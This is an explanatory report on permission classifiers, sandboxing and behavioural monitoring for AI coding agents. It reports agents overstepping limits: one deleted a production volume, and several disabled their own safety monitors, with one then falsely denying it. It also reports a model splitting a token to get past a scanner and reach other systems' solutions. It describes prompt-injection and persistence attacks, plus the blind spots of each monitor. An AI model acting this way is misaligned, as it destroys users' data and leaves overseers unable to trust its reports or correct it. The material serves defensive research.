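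The classifier loses some useful evidence as a result. If an agent tries to delete a job called `abc123`, the classifier can't check whether the name came from a search or the agent made it up. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested.

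Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action would do, whatever its wording. When an agent writes a script and then runs it, both steps are tool calls, so the classifier can evaluate the script's contents. It can't evaluate a script that came with the repository, because those contents would appear only in tool results, which the classifier isn't shown.

The default policy has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, disabling logging, scanning for credentials and deploying to production. At first the classifier trusts only the repository the agent is working in, but an organisation can add its own servers and services. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reasons about the action before deciding again.

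Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside:

| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage eliminates most false positives but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

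In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

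Ambiguous requests may be much harder still to judge. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that used deliberately vague instructions, in which auto mode reportedly missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code escalates to the user. A false positive therefore usually leads to just one extra attempt, so it is practical to run the classifier on so many actions.

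Anthropic also has the classifier review each task when an agent hands it to a sub-agent. The classifier that watches the sub-agent treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so any task would look authorised at that stage.

By August 2026, Anthropic had expanded the classifier's input to include whether there is unsaved work to lose before a command such as `git reset --hard`, and whether the destination of a push is public. Anthropic also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to an outside address. After these changes, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

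### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI gave Codex a similar reviewer in April 2026. It checks only the actions that the sandbox forbids, such as using the network or writing outside the workspace. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without the reviewer, the agent would have interrupted the user 720 times.

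According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, so it could find out where `abc123` came from, which Anthropic's classifier can't. But it may also read planted instructions and the agent's arguments for approval. Anthropic's classifier got worse at catching overeager actions when it received such material, which is evidence for withholding it, though OpenAI's reviewer may respond differently.

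Trębacz and colleagues report that, on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that ran code or sent data outside because of planted instructions. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering, but they say many of the additional misses weren't serious.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. This figure measures agreement with users, so it doesn't establish that the reviewer wrongly denies fewer than 1% of requests. If users sometimes approve harmful requests without reading them, some of the reviewer's approvals were mistakes too.

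The reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent can delete the developer's unsaved work inside the workspace without review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a request that looks harmless.

### Approval fatigue

Before these reviewers existed, users usually had to approve each command at a prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default, it reported 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, though, so they don't simply agree to everything.

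Most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through the session showed a clearly dangerous command in one of the approval prompts. Only the text of the prompt was changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring.

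Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

This is good evidence of fatigue, but the comparison probably overstates the classifier's advantage. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A developer might look more carefully at a command that could delete their own database. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default. Even so, caring more seems unlikely to close a gap between 14% and 89%.

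Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. According to a model's grading, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

Fatigue also leads people to remove the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. In June 2026, about half of active users of its command-line version had written their own rules to allow shell commands. Many of those rules covered a whole interpreter such as `python`, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's own staff. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

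The prompts can encourage this. In Claude Code, answering "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command saves a permanent rule for the repository. When a Codex user overrides a denial, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. Codex's narrower approval is safer because one careless click can't authorise later commands.

### Decisions to leave to a person

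Thakker wants a coding agent to ask before it changes shared infrastructure or data, whether by applying a configuration, deploying, migrating a database or deleting something. He also wants a person to approve each new dependency. Once an agent has read material from outsiders, he wants it to get approval before it sends data out or does anything else with serious consequences. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

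These decisions also often depend on what the user wants, and the auto mode classifier makes most of its mistakes on that question. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent prepares to delete branches from the shared server. A model has to guess whether the user meant only the branches on their laptop, which the user can answer directly.

Asking less often isn't enough, because Anthropic's testers approved more than four out of five dangerous commands even early in the session. The prompt also has to make the consequence obvious, for example "This will delete 14 branches that other people can use", and not just show a line of shell code. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people consider a description of what the agent intends to do, although many of those rejections were probably about the software's design and not its safety.

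Another engineer should approve the most serious changes in a separate review, as in the Terraform example, because the user at the agent's prompt is in the middle of a task and wants it finished. Thakker would enforce the agent's most important limits outside its command policy, with branch protection in version control and access to credentials in the identity system, so that they still hold if the agent gets past that policy.

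## Tracing what a command does and where data goes

Checking the text of a command such as `make test` doesn't reveal its effects. The alternative is to run the command, record its effects, and decide whether to keep them. This is safe if the command runs in a disposable copy of the file system and its network requests wait for approval. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built such a system, *Tether*, for agents with shell access. It also tracks where sensitive data goes, so it can refuse an upload that it would have allowed earlier.

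### Running first and deciding afterwards

Tether's disposable copy relies on a method developed for the Linux tool `try` and described in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Copying the whole disk for every command would take far too long, so `try` uses an overlay file system, which puts an empty writable layer on top of the real files. When a command opens a file, the kernel looks in the top layer first and then in the real files below. If the command changes a file, the kernel saves the new version in the top layer. If the command deletes a file, a marker in the top layer hides the original, which stays where it was. The command can use all the real machine's programs and settings, but its changes collect in one separate directory.

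Tether handles each command in five steps:

1. It sets up a fresh top layer and starts the command there, while `strace`, a standard Linux tool, records the system calls.
2. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request. Tether works out what the command has done so far, checks that against the policy, and forwards or drops the request.
3. If the command leaves processes running in the background, Tether pauses them.
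4. Tether translates the recorded system calls into a short list of actions, such as "copied this file to that one", and checks the list against the policy.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether moves the changes into the real file system and lets any paused processes continue. Otherwise, it ends those processes and discards the top layer.

The command runs only once, and Tether keeps the effects of the same run that it checked. If there were a trial run followed by a real one, a script could behave well the first time and badly the second.

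Network requests are the exception, because nobody can take one back after the proxy has forwarded it. The proxy often has to forward a request before the command can continue; for example, `pip` can't install a package it hasn't downloaded. If the command later does something forbidden, Tether can discard the changed files but can't recall the request. Stopping a deletion like the one at PocketOS would therefore depend entirely on the decision in step 2.

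*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before a risky command and restores it if the command ends with an error. This cleans up after a failed installation, but a command that deletes the wrong directory usually reports success, so it would not trigger a rollback.

### From system calls to actions

One command can make thousands of system calls, most of them irrelevant to security. Tether reduces them to eleven kinds of action, including reading, writing, copying, deleting, uploading and gaining administrator rights. The component that does this, Isolate, keeps a list of the files each process has read, and passes the list on when one process sends data to another. It then interprets the process's output according to where the output goes:

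- **To a file.** Isolate records a copy from the file on the list, or a combination if there are several. If the list is empty, it records a plain write.
- **To the terminal.** Isolate records that the agent has read every file on the list, because the harness returns terminal output to the model.
- **To the network.** Isolate records an upload of every file on the list. It notes both the numerical address and the host name, so a false name can't hide the real address.

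Isolate is designed to overestimate data flow. System calls show that a process read `a.txt` and then wrote `b.txt`, but not what it did with the data. Isolate therefore treats `b.txt` as containing the contents of `a.txt`, even if the program only counted lines. This can block harmless work, but the opposite assumption would let a program leak data by reading a file and writing it out again.

### Security labels and the state

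Tether attaches a security label to each file and applies rules about where data with that label may go. This is called information-flow control, and Denning described its mathematics in 1976. In Tether's test policy, each label has a confidentiality level (Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret) and an integrity level (Trusted < Untrusted). In both, a higher level means more restrictions.

When data from two sources mixes, the result's label takes the higher level in each part. This operation is called the join, written *a* ⊔ *b*. For example, joining (Internal, Untrusted) with (Sensitive, Trusted) gives (Sensitive, Untrusted). The notation *a* ⊑ *b* means that *a* is no higher than *b* in either part. Neither of the two labels being joined in the example is ⊑ the other, because each is higher in one part.

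At any moment, Tether's state consists of three things:

- *T*, the label of everything the agent has read so far, which starts at the lowest level;
- *P*, the agent's privilege level, either user or administrator;
- σ, a table of labels, in which σ(*f*) is the label of file *f*.

Each action the policy allows updates the state. These are the most important rules, slightly simplified:

| Action | Change to the state |
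|---|---|
| The agent reads *f* | *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) |
| A command copies *f* to *g* | σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*) |
| The agent writes its own text to *g* | σ(*g*) becomes σ(*g*) ⊔ *T* |
| A command uploads *f* | None, but the policy first checks σ(*f*) and *T* |
| A command gains administrator rights | *P* becomes administrator |

Copying replaces the old label because it replaces the old contents, so copying a public template over a sensitive file changes that file's label to public. (The full rule also joins the new label with one for the destination folder.) Copying leaves *T* unchanged because the data never reaches the model. Reading can raise *T*, and none of the rules lowers it.

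### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can access a company's server inventory, `data/servers.csv`. The inventory is Sensitive and all other files are Public. The agent may upload status reports to `api.github.com`, but the inventory must not go there, so the policy allows uploads only of Public files. The agent runs three commands:

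| Step | Command | Label of `report.txt` before | Decision | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over `report.txt` | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a check based only on the command's text must allow both or refuse both. Copying the inventory through a temporary file doesn't get around the rule, because the label follows each copy. The agent can still copy a public template to `status.txt` and upload that.

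If the agent prints the inventory with `cat`, however, *T* becomes Sensitive. The paper's fuller policy checks *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) before an upload to an outside host, so it then refuses to upload even `status.txt`. It does this because an agent that has read the inventory could put parts of it in the request itself. But a script that reads the inventory and prints only "no errors" also makes *T* Sensitive, because Isolate treats any output from that script as a read of the inventory. The user in the example wants the agent to check the inventory locally and also upload reports. Under the fuller policy, the agent would generally have to upload the reports first. One remedy is declassification, a rule that lowers a label under certain conditions. Sistla and colleagues say it would be easy to add, but they left it out because their test policy didn't need it.

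### Allowlists and event histories

A stateless allowlist evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones. OpenShell can control which program may send data to `api.github.com`, but it cannot connect the contents of the upload in step 3 with the inventory. Cedar, a language for writing permission rules, has the same limitation.

Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, goes further by letting rules refer to an agent's past actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) identifies this as the main difference from Cedar. A Dogwood rule could block the upload of a file if the agent had copied the inventory over it in the past 24 hours, the longest period Dogwood covers by default. But Dogwood logs events and doesn't label files, so a rule has to reconstruct the data's route from the log, and each additional copy along that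 route needs another rule.

If there are *m* ways to copy a file and the rules must cover up to *k* copies in a row, the rules need *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*k* patterns. With three ways to copy and up to four copies, that is 120 patterns. A single broad rule could block uploads of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block the harmless `status.txt`.

| Control | Upload after one copy | Upload after two copies | Upload of harmless `status.txt` |
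|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell, with the host allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dogwood, one-copy rule | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dogwood, broad rule | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Tether | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

Tether's own developers made this comparison without testing the systems side by side. They couldn't run Dogwood with AWS's sandbox on their benchmarks because that sandbox has its own restricted shell and can't run arbitrary Linux programs. They acknowledge that Dogwood can count actions and limit their rate, which Tether can't yet do.

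### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The proofs and the running monitor use the same definition of the policy language, so no separate translation can introduce errors.

Some of the proofs apply to every policy. If one rule refuses an action, adding more permissive rules can't reverse the refusal. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a refused action leaves the state unchanged.

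The others establish seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy used in the tests. One is that data labelled Secret never reaches a host outside the local network. Another is that an agent can't gain administrator rights once it has read Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data. The proofs use induction. Each shows that a guarantee holds at the start and that no allowed action can break it, so it holds after any number of actions. A language model helped write the proofs, but this doesn't make them less reliable, because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step.

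The guarantees concern lists of abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload". They apply to a real computer only if Isolate derives the right list from the system calls and the kernel, the tracing, the overlay, the proxy and Lean's own software all work correctly. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to contain accidents, not programs that try to bypass it. A company that expects such programs should put a stronger boundary, such as a virtual machine, around the whole system.

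The labels have to be right as well. The test policy treats a file that matches no labelling rule as Public and Trusted, and it allows any action that matches no rule, which is the opposite of default-deny. This policy would have blocked the agent from reading the file that held the PocketOS token if the file had been labelled Secret, but without a label the token would have counted as public.

Since the proofs don't cover Isolate, Sistla and colleagues tested it by generating random chains of file operations, carrying them out through many different Linux mechanisms, and comparing Isolate's results with the correct ones. They then told a Gemini model to steal or alter a protected file. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the team fixed gaps such as missing support for hard links, which give one file several names. No proof about the policy could have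 revealed these gaps. The final result covers only ten tasks, and a second model discarded any action outside Tether's scope.

### Results within Tether's scope

Sistla and colleagues ran their main test on two benchmarks with recorded trajectories. A trajectory is everything an agent does on one task. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration in 88 Linux containers, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in ten simulated production environments. In the harmless trajectories the agent does only its assigned task, while in the harmful ones it also pursues a malicious side task. The team replayed the trajectories step by step through Tether and counted only those in which every action ran in the foreground and was a kind Tether can trace and model.

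They also tested Claude Code's auto mode on the same trajectories, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy and each task's lists added to its instructions.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful trajectories caught | Harmless trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
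| | Auto mode, with policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto mode, with policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Auto mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
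| | Auto mode, with policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Most of auto mode's false positives came from blocking file edits that the task description allowed. Adding the policy reduced these, but auto mode then caught slightly fewer attacks overall because it was inconsistent about refusing hosts that weren't on the allowlist. With either set of rules, it missed attacks hidden in scripts. Its verdict on the same trajectory also sometimes changed between runs.

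The 9.7% false-positive rate is per trajectory, whereas the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reported is per tool call. If each call has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a trajectory of 25 calls has about a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong block, so the two results may be compatible.

The test is independent of Anthropic, but its authors all work at Google or Google DeepMind and are evaluating their own system against a competitor's. It favours Tether in other ways too:

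- The trajectories are the ones Tether can model. Auto mode has no such restriction.
- The team refined the shared policy by running it on benchmark trajectories, so the results don't show how well the policy would do on unfamiliar work. They didn't use the malicious side tasks when they set the labels and allowlists for each task.
- They tested an open-source implementation of auto mode running on Claude Sonnet 5, not Claude Code itself.

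On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only two attacks and flagged a third as many harmless trajectories as Tether did. Most of Tether's overall advantage comes from the smaller benchmark. Even if the 344 harmful trajectories were a random sample of all attacks within scope, catching all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 0.9%.

### The 74 false alarms

In 50 of the 74 harmless trajectories that Tether flagged, the agent edited a protected file such as `/etc/passwd` without being asked to, for example while installing a package. In another seven, it contacted a host that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to flag these 57, and suggest that it could ask the user in such cases. That seems fair for an undeclared host, but installing a package often changes system files, and asking each time would add to approval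 fatigue.

The other 17 false alarms involved reads of Secret or Sensitive files. Suppose an agent looks for a setting with `grep -r timeout /`, which searches every file on the machine. `grep` has to read each file, including private keys, to find out whether it contains the word. It prints only the matching lines, possibly none of them from a key. But `grep` does the matching in its own memory, without system calls that would show which data it discarded. Isolate records that a process read a key and then printed something, just as it would if the agent had printed the key. Tether therefore treats the key as read and blocks the search, or blocks later actions if the file was only Sensitive.

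Better labels can't fix this, because the key really is secret. A sandbox that hides the key from the agent's commands would prevent the false alarm, since `grep` could no longer read it. The agent could also search only the project folder, which is usually all it needs.

### What the main test left out

The 100% applies only to trajectories within Tether's scope. Sistla and colleagues excluded some trajectories because they couldn't reproduce an outside service or replay the recording to the end. The other excluded trajectories fall into three groups.

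**Background services.** `strace` stops when the foreground command ends, so it doesn't record what a process later does in the background. For example, an agent could schedule a job to send a file an hour later.

**Databases.** Isolate can detect a connection to a database but doesn't model what a query does to the data inside, so it can't follow a secret from one table to another or into a later query's results.

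**Some harmful actions break no data-flow rule.** For example, an agent with permission to edit a source file can add a security flaw to it. The edit goes to a permitted file and moves no secret data, so the labels don't distinguish it from a normal edit.

For the first two groups, Sistla and colleagues tried a stricter policy that blocks all background processes and database access. It could intercept another 36.3% of MonitoringBenchHonest trajectories and 71.5% of those in LinuxArena. But it intercepts harmless work as well as harmful work, and the researchers give no false-positive rate for it. A developer whose agent works on a database could hardly use it without constant exceptions.

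The third group accounts for 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest trajectories and 22.1% of LinuxArena's. The content of these trajectories has to be judged, and Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a language model to do this. The paper isn't entirely clear about which set of trajectories the percentages are based on, but they are large enough that Tether's 100% is weak evidence of its recall on all the attacks in either benchmark.

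### Letting a model judge the effects

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, also run each command before accepting it, but let a language model decide. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container and runs the command there with the network disabled. It reduces the system calls to a report, typically under 1 KB, that lists changed files, attempted connections and reads of protected files. For small text files, the report includes the changes themselves. The model receives this report along with the user's request and the conversation. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

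In one test, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, but the Makefile also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, which the user had requested. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. Tether has no rule for this kind of harm, because no data went anywhere it shouldn't.

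To measure the value of observing effects, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user wants but also deletes or overwrites another file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and the same command, but a harmless tool. They then gave one model different evidence:

| Evidence given to the model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
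| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A model made the predictions by reading the command and the scripts it referred to. These predictions prevented even more harm than observation did, but the approving model still classed most of the safe twins as suspicious. The main benefit of running the command is that harmless commands are approved.

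Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and auto mode reduced that only to 62.7%. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, the rates were 19.7% without approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Wu and colleagues designed the first set of tasks to hide harm inside tools, the situation Caper is for, and they ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's. But Sistla's team, using different tasks and a different model, also found that auto mode misses harm inside scripts. The agreement between two independent teams is fairly strong evidence of this weakness, and it fits the limits on what auto mode's classifier receives.

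Who judges the effects also matters. The file system described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) holds an agent's changes in a staging area and shows the agent a summary after each command. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those ended in harm. Caper gives the decision to a separate model, but that model can misread a report or follow instructions planted in it, so Caper offers no guarantee comparable to Tether's proofs. Caper's report also covers only a single run, so it could miss harm that a tool does in a later one.

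### Running cost

Sistla and colleagues say that `strace` noticeably slowed their experiments, but they give no figures. They plan to replace it with a faster method such as eBPF, which ActPlane uses.

Measurements of similar systems give a rough idea of Tether's overhead. With `try`, a trivial command took 165 milliseconds, most of it spent setting up and removing the overlay. Five scripts written by a language model took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as usual. Those runs didn't trace system calls, and Tether has to trace reads and writes as well as file openings, so it is probably slower. Caper's staging and tracing added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Its model took longer, with a median of 3.2 seconds to decide. A delay of a few seconds per command is acceptable for an agent that works unattended, but a developer waiting for an answer would notice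 it.

Writing the policy also takes work. Sistla and colleagues had a language model propose rules, tested them on benchmark trajectories, checked the seven guarantees in Lean, and repeated the process until the policy no longer blocked too much. They note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years to develop. They could reuse their 24 rules for every task, but they set each task's labels, permitted paths and permitted hosts from its description. A coding agent may get a dozen new tasks a day, each needing its own settings. If a model writes those settings from the user's request, its mistakes can allow a leak even if every proof about the policy is correct.

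## What behavioural monitoring should detect

A gate does nothing more after it allows a command, and Tether stops tracing when the foreground command ends. Behavioural monitoring continues for as long as the agent works, and sometimes for days afterwards, so it can assess a whole trajectory instead of one command.

### What to record

No single source of records covers everything an agent does. At PocketOS, five kinds of record could each have captured a different part of the deletion:

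| Record | Where a monitor gets it | What it could have shown at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their results | The harness | The agent's search for a token, and its deletion request |
| Process tree | The kernel | The program that sent the request, with the agent's shell as its parent |
| File and network events | The kernel and the egress proxy | A read of a file unrelated to the task, then a connection to Railway |
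| Credential use | The credential proxy or the service itself | A token for managing domains deleting a storage volume |
| Stated reasoning | The model's output | The decision to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume |

Credential use is easy to overlook because an outside provider often holds the record. In this case, that record would have been very clear evidence if someone had noted the token's purpose when they created it.

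These records grow quickly. In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) describe a session they captured at Sysdig, a security vendor. The agent looped five times in ten seconds and the developer received one response, but the kernel recorded 64 `execve` events, in which a process starts running a new program. Finding the agent's processes also takes some work. Codex has its own executable, but Google's Gemini CLI runs inside the computer's shared Node interpreter, so a rule that looks for `node` also matches every other Node program on the machine.

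The model's stated reasoning can explain an action that looks ambiguous in the other records, but it can also mislead. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for this reason. A monitor that does use the reasoning should check it against what the kernel recorded.

### How AgentSight links model traffic to kernel events

A kernel record lacks the reason for an action, and a harness record lacks most of its effects. *AgentSight* joins the two without any change to the agent's code:

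1. Before a harness encrypts a request to the model, it passes the plain text to a function in a library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches an eBPF probe to that function and another to the function that decrypts the response, so it can copy both texts.
2. A second eBPF program follows every process that descends from the agent. It records the programs they start, the files they open and the connections they make, and it discards events from unrelated processes.
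3. A correlation engine looks for the model response that led to each event. It considers whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event closely followed a response (within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds), and whether a file name, address or command from the response reappears in the system call.
4. AgentSight turns the linked events into a log and asks a second model, in the role of a security analyst, to judge them.

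In one test of AgentSight, a user asked an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it read `/etc/passwd` and send the file to a collection server as a supposed build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second model gave the sequence a high attack score because it didn't fit the agent's stated goal. This was a single staged attack, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for ordinary work. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

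AgentSight can't link an action to a model response when the action happens later and outside the agent's process tree. Suppose a hijacked agent writes a script and schedules it with `cron`, a system service that runs commands at set times. An hour later, `cron` starts the script, which connects to the attacker's computer and gives the attacker a shell. AgentSight doesn't follow the script's process because it descends from `cron`, and any response from the model came long before.

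*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each new prompt a number. Its monitor attaches the number to the agent's processes and to every file they write. Any process that later opens or runs such a file gets the number too, so the script's connection an hour later can still be traced to the original prompt. The method resembles Tether's labels, except that the number identifies the source of an action rather than the sensitivity of data.

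AgentLoupe also links separate sessions. In a second test, one session wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions. A later session read the file and ran the planted command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe gave the new request its own number and recorded a link to the earlier request.

Bao and colleagues traced both attacks. They infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss them, but leave a side-by-side test of such attacks to future work. They haven't measured how often AgentLoupe attaches a number wrongly or fails to attach one. If an agent writes to a file that many programs read, for instance, the number could spread to work unrelated to the agent. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8% to the running time of three programming tasks, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight.

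### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own records can remove the evidence of a mistake, intentionally or not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent fixing a testing system had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not.

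Both cases could be innocent. An alert is a kind of message, and the copied code may not have included a monitor. The false denial is harder to excuse, though an agent can be wrong about what it has changed. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and was still trying to determine whether the agents were overzealous or tended to evade monitoring.

The defence is the same under either reading. The program that collects the records should run outside the agent's sandbox and under a different account. It should immediately send each event to storage where the agent's credentials don't allow changes or deletions. The storage system should also raise an alert when records stop arriving, because otherwise people can't tell a disabled monitor from a well-behaved agent. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

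The records need protection from people as well, because AgentSight copies the decrypted text that passes between the agent and the model. That text may include private source code or a key that the agent has printed.

### Nine behaviours and their innocent explanations

Most of the behaviours worth detecting are also things that a developer might do on an ordinary day:

| Behaviour | Sign in the records | Innocent explanation |
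|---|---|---|
| Reading credentials the task doesn't need | One of the agent's processes opens a private key or a cloud credential file | A search of the whole disk opens every file |
| Contacting undeclared hosts | A connection to a host that isn't on the task's list | A package installer follows a redirect to a download server |
| Changing privileges | A command runs with `sudo`, or a process changes its user ID | A system package needs administrator rights to install |
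| Installing something that persists | A new scheduled job, system service, Git hook or line in a start-up file | The user asked for a nightly backup |
| Altering its own settings, logs or safety options | A write to the agent's settings, a launch option that turns off approvals, or a gap in the log | The user asked the agent to change its configuration |
| Leaving processes running | A process is still alive after the session that started it has ended | The agent started a web server so that the user could try the result |
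| Mass deletion | Many deletions in a short time, or one request that removes a database | The agent is clearing out old build files |
| Repeating a refused action by other means | A refusal, then a different command with the same effect | The agent misread the refusal as a technical fault |
| Unsanctioned coordination between agents | Two agents use the same account, or leave messages for each other outside their task | Someone assigned both agents to the same repository |

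Alerts for harmful deletions should depend on whether anyone can restore what the agent is deleting, for example from version control or a backup. The number of deletions is a poor signal, because an agent that clears a build directory may delete ten thousand files that the next build will recreate, whereas the harmful deletion at PocketOS took one request.

The monitor should flag persistence when the agent writes a scheduled job or a line in a start-up file. By the time the job runs, it may look like routine operating system work unless the monitor can trace it back to the agent, as AgentLoupe does.

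Repeated attempts at a refused action are harder to recognise, because Claude Code tells an agent to look for a safer approach after a refusal, so the developer wants it to try a different command. The warning sign is a new command that would produce the effect that the check refused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from a model built to work autonomously for long periods. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem and tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them when the program ran, so that the complete token never appeared in the text.

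Each step might have passed a check on its own, so a monitor needs to record the refusal, what the agent was trying to reach and what it did next. In this case the stated reasoning would have been enough to detect the workaround, because the model wrote that it was getting around the scanner.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a specified sign appears. Falco, the monitoring tool that uses eBPF, has long applied such rules to servers and containers. On 12 May 2026 its developers released Prempti, an experimental project that applies them to an agent's tool calls. Grasso explains in *Introducing Prempti* that a hook in the harness sends each call to Falco before the call runs. Falco checks the call against its rules, and Prempti then allows it, refuses it or asks the user. Grasso recommends starting in monitor mode, which only logs the results, to learn what the agent normally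 accesses.

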